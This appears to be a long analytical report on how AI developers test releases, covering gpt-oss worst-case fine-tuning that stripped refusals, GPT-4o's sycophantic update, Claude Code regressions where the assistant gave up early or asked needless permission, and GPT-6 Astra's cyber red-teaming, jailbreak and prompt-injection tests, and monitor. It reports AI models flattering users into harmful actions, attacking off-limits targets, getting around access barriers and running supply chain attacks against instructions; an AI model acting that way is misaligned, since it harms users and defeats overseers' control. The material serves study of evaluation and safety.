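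The OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and millions of dollars of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it further in biology, on relevant tasks with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, on hacking contests.

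They compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's own services. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help to create known biological threats. The retrained model was weaker than o3 overall, though about equal to it in biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to existing risks, which contributed to its decision to go ahead.

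OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the model's training data, hoping to limit what an attacker could recover. This had no clear effect, since the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction.

The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because the researchers didn't retrain the competitors, which might have improved too. But the test depended on the researchers' idea of the worst case, and attackers who keep their downloaded copies can use training methods and tools that didn't exist in August 2025. The researchers also left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from dangerous in that field. OpenAI had outsiders examine its method before release. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), reviewed how OpenAI had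 tested the model but not whether releasing it was wise.

### Can outsiders make up for the loss of recall?

Supporters of open models reply that anyone can inspect and test them. Epic's history partly supports this argument. Singh called for more open-source prediction models that outsiders can easily check and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless. Rao and colleagues cite a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internal workings. A downloaded model also stays the same until its user changes it, so a hospital can test one version thoroughly without the developer replacing it. And the hospital can run the model on its own computers, without sending patients' records to another company.

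OpenAI launched a public contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, including lying and other deceptive behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Thousands of testers may find problems that a developer's own staff would not think to look for.

But they test the model, and much of what matters happens when it is used. The Michigan researchers discovered the sepsis alarm's failures because they had the hospital's records. They could not have learned how many patients it missed from the model's formula alone. Finding a flaw also does not remove it from copies already downloaded. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, considers releasing open weights inherently dangerous for reasons like these.

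How much outside testing helps therefore depends on who the fault harms. A hospital that learns its open model misreads medical records has good reason to install a correction. But an attacker would avoid a correction that stops the model from giving useful help with a cyberattack, and a published description of the flaw may show others how to exploit it. Protection against that second kind of fault has to come mostly from tests before release.

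## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: every measure looked good and the behaviour was bad

OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can replace the model behind it in about a day. This puts it in nearly the same position as the web shop, whereas it can't recall an open-weight model. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had done well in testing but behaved badly in use. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

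### How OpenAI tested an update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year. For each one, its engineers tested many small changes to post-training separately, then combined them into a single model and tested the result.

Lab evaluations covered the model's maths, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it at length to judge how it felt to use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. The most capable new models also needed tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

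Finally, a small number of users received the new model in an A/B test. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used the product. For the April update, engineers narrowed many versions down to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. One of these, called HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

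### Good changes that were harmful together

After reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour depends on which replies earned a high score. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changed how ChatGPT used memory (what it retains about a user from earlier conversations). Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

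A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old scoring rates a frank reply 3 points higher than a flattering one. The new reward for thumbs-up cuts that lead by 1.2 points, the memory change by 1.1 and the fresher data by 0.9. The frank reply still wins after any one or two of these changes. After all three, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points, and training makes it more common. The effects of real changes may not simply add up, which makes them even harder to predict.

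Aims that seem harmless can also conflict. According to the title of a *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026), training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

Ordinary software has interaction bugs too, such as CrowdStrike's mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values. OpenAI had a simple one in January 2026, when it shortened how long its GPT-5.2 model thought under two settings and accidentally did the same under a third. OpenAI took 25 days to correct the mistake, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In ordinary code, an engineer can usually find the place where two changes conflict. This doesn't work for changes to a model's training, because they all adjust the same parameters. To find the harmful combination, OpenAI might have to train more versions of the model with some changes left out, and ten changes can form 1,013 combinations of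 two or more.

But OpenAI tested the finished model with all the changes in it, so it didn't need to try every combination to catch the fault. The interaction between the changes may explain how the model became sycophantic, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI released it.

The training changes may not be the whole cause either. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's system prompt, which included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe". If the text is genuine, it probably also encouraged flattery.

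### Why OpenAI released it

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work hadn't become part of the release process.

Other researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, by Perez and colleagues, found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

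Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the new model felt slightly off. According to the post-mortem, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team never recorded its concern as a formal test result, but they give different impressions of how clear the warning was.

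OpenAI's testers had misgivings about the model, but the other results were good, and OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test liked it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considers this decision the biggest mistake. He also compares OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

### Why a bigger A/B test would not have helped

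A canary release catches faults that make its measurements worse, and more traffic lets it detect smaller ones. The fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update made the measurements better, so a bigger test would have made OpenAI more confident about releasing a sycophantic model. Suppose 52% of users prefer the new version when they see replies from both. With 1,000 comparisons, the result usually varies by about 1.6 percentage points, so a lead that small could easily be luck. With 100,000 comparisons, it varies by only 0.16 points, which leaves no doubt that users prefer the new version.

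Experimental evidence suggests that people reward this behaviour. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues had about 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. They report that participants rated the sycophantic version higher for quality and trust and were more likely to want to use it again, which are similar to the measures on which HH won. The same participants also became less willing to repair the conflict, an effect that thumbs-up ratings don't measure.

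Timing makes the problem worse. A user can rate a reply within seconds, but may not learn for weeks that it was bad advice. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Even a small A/B test would have been enough to detect the problem if OpenAI had measured sycophancy, because the test produced plenty of replies from the new model. Suppose 5% of the old version's replies and 10% of the new version's were sycophantic. A reviewer who checked 1,000 replies from each would find about 50 and 100 sycophantic ones, a difference more than four times the typical variation due to chance.

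OpenAI's monitoring did work on another model in June 2025. The company withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, after less than a week because its automated tools had detected more replies with content flags. Those tools were designed to detect bad replies, so their results got worse when the model did.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It hadn't announced the update in advance, and its release note mentioned only "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Users soon complained loudly about the flattery. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable.

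Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, which is quick to do but usually affects a model less than further training does. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday it announced that free users had the earlier version again and that paying subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

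ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, which helped OpenAI discover the fault. Even if only one user in 10,000 complained, that would be 50,000 complaints. After the public release, people could describe what was wrong in their own words, which revealed the fault. The A/B test had missed it because OpenAI's main measurements counted only approval and use.

### What OpenAI promised and did

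In its two statements, OpenAI promised to change how it tests models, decides whether to launch them and communicates with users. Its system cards and release notes show how far it had kept these promises by August 2026.

| Promise | Progress by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | Done for GPT-5 in August 2025, but no such test appears in the August 2026 card for ChatGPT's default models |
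| Let problems of behaviour block a launch | Hard to judge from outside |
| Give more weight to hands-on testing | Hard to judge from outside |
| Sometimes invite volunteers to an "alpha" test | No mention in the release notes |
| Improve lab evaluations | Done in part, with new tests for emotional reliance and long simulated conversations |
| Announce updates with their known limitations | Done for a voice update in June 2025, but the notes on the default model's 2026 updates list no limitations |
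| Let users choose among several personalities | Done |

OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead as saying that the May 2026 update made improvements on sycophancy. The official release note for that update doesn't mention sycophancy, although OpenAI had promised to explain such changes better.

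A launch in August 2026 gives some idea of how OpenAI now weighs conflicting evidence. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's system card for the release, the new default model for paying users did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9% in this deliberately difficult test. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies and that it would keep investigating the disagreement. As in April 2025, it went ahead despite a warning sign in offline testing. But this time OpenAI had measured undesirable replies directly in its online experiments, which is much better evidence of safety than users' approval.

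### Whether sycophancy has fallen

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward during GPT-5's training. A model trained this way may become less sycophantic, or it may learn forms of flattery that the scoring misses. The figures from real traffic can't show which happened if OpenAI scored those replies the same way. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the short-term improvement as real but raises the concern that training against visible flattery will eventually make flattery harder to notice.

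Independent studies find that the problem is widespread. Cheng and her colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Giving the same content in a more neutral tone didn't change its effect on users, so a developer can't solve the problem just by removing gushing praise.

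A trend is harder to establish because researchers measure different things. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses one benchmark for how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another for how often it repeats the user's opinions, and a third for how far it protects the user's self-image. A model could improve on one and get worse on another. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) criticises the field for relying on automated scoring and almost never asking people whether they find the replies sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that test results change substantially when the user's message is a question instead of an assertion.

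### Did the process fail or work?

OpenAI noticed the fault within three days of starting the rollout and had largely reversed the update within five. People who favour releasing software and learning from its use can fairly call this a success. The company argues that it can't predict every subtle change in tone or style, and that real use helps it find such problems. Months of extra testing might not have revealed the fault without a measure of sycophancy. For most users, the harm was probably a few days of excessive praise.

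One reason to think the process failed is that, before the launch, OpenAI knew about the risk, its own rules discouraged the behaviour, and its testers were uneasy. The rollback also didn't end the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, released in late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT that way. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

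Within days, OpenAI corrected the flattery that users found ridiculous, but a milder form lasted for months. Users who enjoy a chatbot's agreement have no reason to report it, and at the time OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some people among so many users would have had a crisis anyway, so it isn't clear from these cases how many sycophancy caused. But they do show that OpenAI needed to look for serious harm directly instead of relying on complaints.

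The commercial pressure has also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

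## Claude Code in March and April 2026: ordinary bugs that AI made hard to see

A product built on a language model can get worse even if nobody changes the model. In spring 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had become forgetful and careless. Claude Code is an ordinary program that lets the language model Claude read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a post-mortem from 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in this program and its instructions. According to the company, the model stayed the same, and software that used Claude directly through Anthropic's API (its interface for other programs) kept working normally.

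| Change | In effect | Purpose | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less thorough work |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A faster, cheaper return to a session | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy replies | Worse code |

### A default that favoured speed

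Claude usually gives better answers if it reasons for longer before replying, and Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long it reasons. In February, Anthropic set the default to high for its new model, Opus 4.6. Some users then waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so the company made it the default on 4 March. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the switch to medium on 7 April.

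This was a deliberate decision, not a bug, and the tests had correctly indicated some loss of quality. But a small average loss can mean a large loss for some users. Suppose lower effort makes no difference on the 90% of tasks that are easy, but cuts the success rate on the other 10% from 50% to 30%. The average success rate falls by 2 percentage points, but a programmer who uses the assistant only for hard tasks sees a fall of 20 points.

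### The reasoning that disappeared

The second change contained a real bug. Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation in a cache to avoid processing it again. If the user stops working for an hour, the copy expires, and the next request is slow and expensive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme example from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, in which a user returns to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and uses up much of their allowance with one message.

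To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. The bug made Claude Code delete it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept editing files but increasingly had no record of why it had chosen its approach. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

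The faulty code passed several reviews by people and programs, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug escaped notice partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Many of the staff also used a different build of Claude Code, meant for testing new features. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

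Stale sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, were normal for some customers. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. More tests of the same kind would not have found the fault, as with CrowdStrike's unused 21st field. A suitable test would have been simple, with an exact oracle. It would have set the clock forward an hour, sent a few messages, and checked that the reasoning from the first was still there.

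Without such a test, engineers had to notice the bug through Claude's behaviour. An ordinary program that loses its working data often crashes or shows an obvious error, but Claude kept writing plausible code. Users saw it perform somewhat worse than before, which could also have been due to bad luck or a hard task.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With access to all the relevant code, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises.

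### Twenty-five words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, the company added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in a final reply. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure their effects and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the length limit on 20 April. It attributes the harm to the limit combined with other prompt changes, as OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's flattery to several changes together.

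The post-mortem doesn't give the number of tasks or the margin of error behind the 3% figure. Someone who runs enough evaluations will find a drop in one of them by chance, although a similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to remove one line of text, because doing so takes almost no effort.

The choice of evaluations may also have mattered, because a strict length limit would improve the score on a test of concision. Anthropic says elsewhere that Claude Code's developers first relied on feedback from staff and users, then added evaluations for narrow qualities such as concision, and later for more complex behaviour.

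### How many tasks it takes to see a small loss

Suppose the old version of a coding assistant completes 70% of tasks and the new version 67%. The sample-size rule for A/B tests applies here too. In its more exact form, an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level takes *n* independent tasks for each version, where

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

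and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The answer is about 3,760 tasks for each version. SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of real programming problems, has only 500. With 500 independent tasks for each version, the same formula gives a smallest reliably detectable drop of about 8 percentage points.

Engineers can do better by giving both versions the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because the same questions tend to be hard for both models, so comparing results question by question removes some of the noise. Suppose that on 8% of tasks only the old version succeeds, and on another 5% only the new one does. The difference is still 3 points, but the two versions' results differ on only 13% of tasks, compared with 43% if they were unrelated. About 1,130 shared tasks are then enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds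 that pairing can sometimes reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison could.

Pairing helps less when a model gives different results on the same task. Claude and similar models choose each token partly at random, and one early choice can change everything that follows. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding assistants ten times each on the 500 problems. One of them, built on the model Devstral-2, solved between 61.8% and 65.0% of the problems, with nothing changed between runs. That range is about as wide as the loss Anthropic was looking for. Another assistant solved 34.4% of the problems on average. Over five attempts, it solved 15.5% of them every time and 52.9% at least once, so it solved about 37% in some attempts but not others.

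Developers can set a model to always choose the most likely token, but this didn't make the results repeatable, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computers' calculations. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first run put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the second solved the problem.

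Repeating the tests averages out this randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, for a typical assistant, detecting a 2-point difference between versions takes about 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. By the same method, detecting a 3-point difference takes 4 runs, or 2,000 attempts, for each version. But a detected difference shows only that performance on those 500 problems has changed. If the problems contain no long pauses, for example, even a thousand runs would not reveal Anthropic's caching bug.

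The machines that run the tests can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Analysts may underestimate the noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

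If each attempt cost $1, an invented figure, detecting a 3-point loss would cost about $2,260 with the paired comparison and $7,520 with the unpaired one. Anthropic has enough revenue to afford either for every change to a system prompt.

### The infrastructure bugs of 2025

Anthropic had struggled to detect a partial loss of quality before. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in August and September of that year in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. A workaround had hidden this third bug until engineers deleted the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

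The routing bug began on 5 August and at first affected only 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. If the model normally succeeded on 70% of requests and every misdirected request failed, overall success would fall only to 69.4%. Detecting that drop would take about 106,000 independent requests for each version, by the formula above. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the bug worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message misdirected. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

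Anthropic's canary releases and benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run more sensitive ones continuously on the systems serving customers.

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code rather than those systems, so even a perfect test of the model through the API would have missed them. But in both years, Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes in 2026 also affected different users at different times, which made the decline look random.

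### A user's evidence from her own logs

In early April, an analysis of Claude Code appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD. The analysis covered 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are actions Claude takes through other software, such as opening a file.

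Claw Times, citing figures from The Register, reports that the average number of files Claude read before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that detected when Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for needless permission found no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day until the end of the month. The analysis also found that Claude's reasoning had become much shorter by late February.

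Cherny disputed the last finding. In the thread *Issue* on the forum Hacker News, he wrote that Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning by default since February, so the logs on users' computers no longer contained it. He said anyone analyzing those logs could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This objection doesn't apply to the number of files read, because the logs record file reads separately.

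The analysis has other weaknesses. Claude wrote the report, which covers one team's work, and that team's code may have become harder to edit as it grew. In February, Anthropic also released Opus 4.6 and let it decide how long to reason, so a decline that began then can't be due only to the three changes in the post-mortem. One of those changes, the length limit, didn't exist until after the analysis appeared, though InfoQ considers the reported symptoms a close match for all three. The logs are best read as good evidence that Claude's behaviour changed for this team, and weaker evidence about the cause.

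Other evidence at the time was mixed. Several users in the Hacker News thread had noticed no decline, and one cited an independent tracker that showed none. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned the theory that people had grown used to Claude and now noticed its flaws more. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cited tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks and the older Opus 4.1 in 51%. By the formula above, establishing a difference that small would take about 39,000 independent tasks per model.

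Many customers suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company told Nolan that rapid growth had stretched its infrastructure, but denied that it deliberately degrades its models. Anthropic did knowingly give up a little quality when it lowered the effort setting, which reduced both computing and waiting time. The published evidence doesn't show how much each of these influenced the decision.

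### Remedies that other software companies already used

Anthropic promised several changes to its process:

- More of its staff will use the same build as customers.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with further tests of what each line does.
- Any change that might reduce the model's intelligence will have a soak period, in which it runs for some time before wider release, followed by a gradual rollout.
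- The automated code reviewer will see more of the related code.

All but the last of these are standard software practices, which Anthropic extended to Claude Code's prompts and settings only after customers had complained for weeks. Like CrowdStrike, Anthropic did less testing before releasing a change to everyone when the change looked smaller than new code.

A gradual rollout would have limited the number of people affected. Claude Code's customers also attempt far more tasks than any laboratory test contains, so sample size is a smaller problem in real use. Anthropic would still need a way to detect automatically when a task went badly. For example, it could compare how often users undo an edit or repeat an instruction, though both also vary with the difficulty of the work.

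Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Relying on users this way was slow. A consultant quoted by LeadDev points out that the post-mortem came about seven weeks after the first change. It also depends on people watching the assistant work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ warns that in automated workflows, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

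## GPT-6 Astra: how a frontier model was tested before release

Customers found most of Claude Code's faults for Anthropic, and some of them got bad edits or lost hours of work as a result. OpenAI couldn't rely on customers to reveal the dangers of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, because a customer who used the model to break into someone else's computers would have no reason to complain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second danger, that the model might attack a system on its own initiative while working on an innocent task. OpenAI had to look for both dangers before release.

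### Measuring how dangerous a model is

OpenAI's rules for this are in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI had rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" in cybersecurity. The next level is "Critical", and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

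- It can find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Web shop software isn't tested this way, because code that calculates delivery charges doesn't become more dangerous as it becomes more accurate. Aircraft makers do apply stricter rules to more dangerous software, but they know from the design which program controls the engines, whereas the developer of a language model has to test it to find out what it can do.

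Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

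OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The rating took some judgement, because the first condition requires success against many systems and OpenAI's published examples of the experts' work cover one browser and one operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges against current software, but Astra solved none in the hardest category.

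Later evidence supports OpenAI's rating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models' only instruction was to take control of the research department's Windows systems, which is close to OpenAI's second condition. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes in 11 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 76%, which is still high.

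A real attack would be harder. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no security team was responding, and that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems too easily. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

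### How the Critical rating changed the release

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI afterwards paused some training for two weeks. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, cited both the attack and this finding. OpenAI held back one large training run until 28 August, confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later.

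The rating first affected OpenAI's own staff, because even internal use of Astra required safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored everything the model did with other software. Astra also had to pass tests of its behaviour and then go through a period of restricted use before OpenAI made it widely available to staff as a coding assistant.

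Outside the company, access depended on who the user was. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme would get the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it in the following days. The general version helps with defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but won't write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At first, only a small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity abilities, and wider access for defenders was to follow.

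OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops actions that look unauthorised. ChatGPT may then ask the user to review the action, while in other companies' products the task ends. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that false alarms may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, so the Critical rating can affect customers who don't use the model's cyber tools.

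### Red-teaming

Red-teamers are people or programs that try to make a system misbehave. Fuzzing does something similar with random inputs, but a red-teamer can read each reply and adjust the next attempt. For a language model, many attempts are "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get the model to do what it was trained to refuse.

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But attackers can keep trying after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so OpenAI also ran tests in which the model passed only if it withstood every attack in a series. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too, but to guard against determined attackers, OpenAI has further safeguards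 behind the model's own refusals.

OpenAI keeps successful jailbreaks and uses them as regression tests. The model could learn to resist only familiar attacks, so OpenAI generated half the prompts in one set of tests with an attacking program that it had kept out of Astra's training. It also had the company Gray Swan test whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could hijack the model. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

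Outside red-teamers can also bring skills that the developer's own testers lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the AI itself, and this worked about half the time.

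### Tests of what Astra does unasked

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the most aligned in the world, meaning roughly that it does what its developer and users intend. Most of the evidence for this came from OpenAI's own tests. In one, the company gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted easier targets nearby that the models were not permitted to attack. In another, it had each model continue 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work, while a language model imitated the replies of other software. This resembles an A/B test on old traffic, with no real files at risk.

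Two outside evaluators also tested Astra's behaviour before release. Apollo Research gave it a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. AISI tested whether it would carry out supply chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The AISI figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and the rest from OpenAI's system card.

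| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended harm in simulated office work | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
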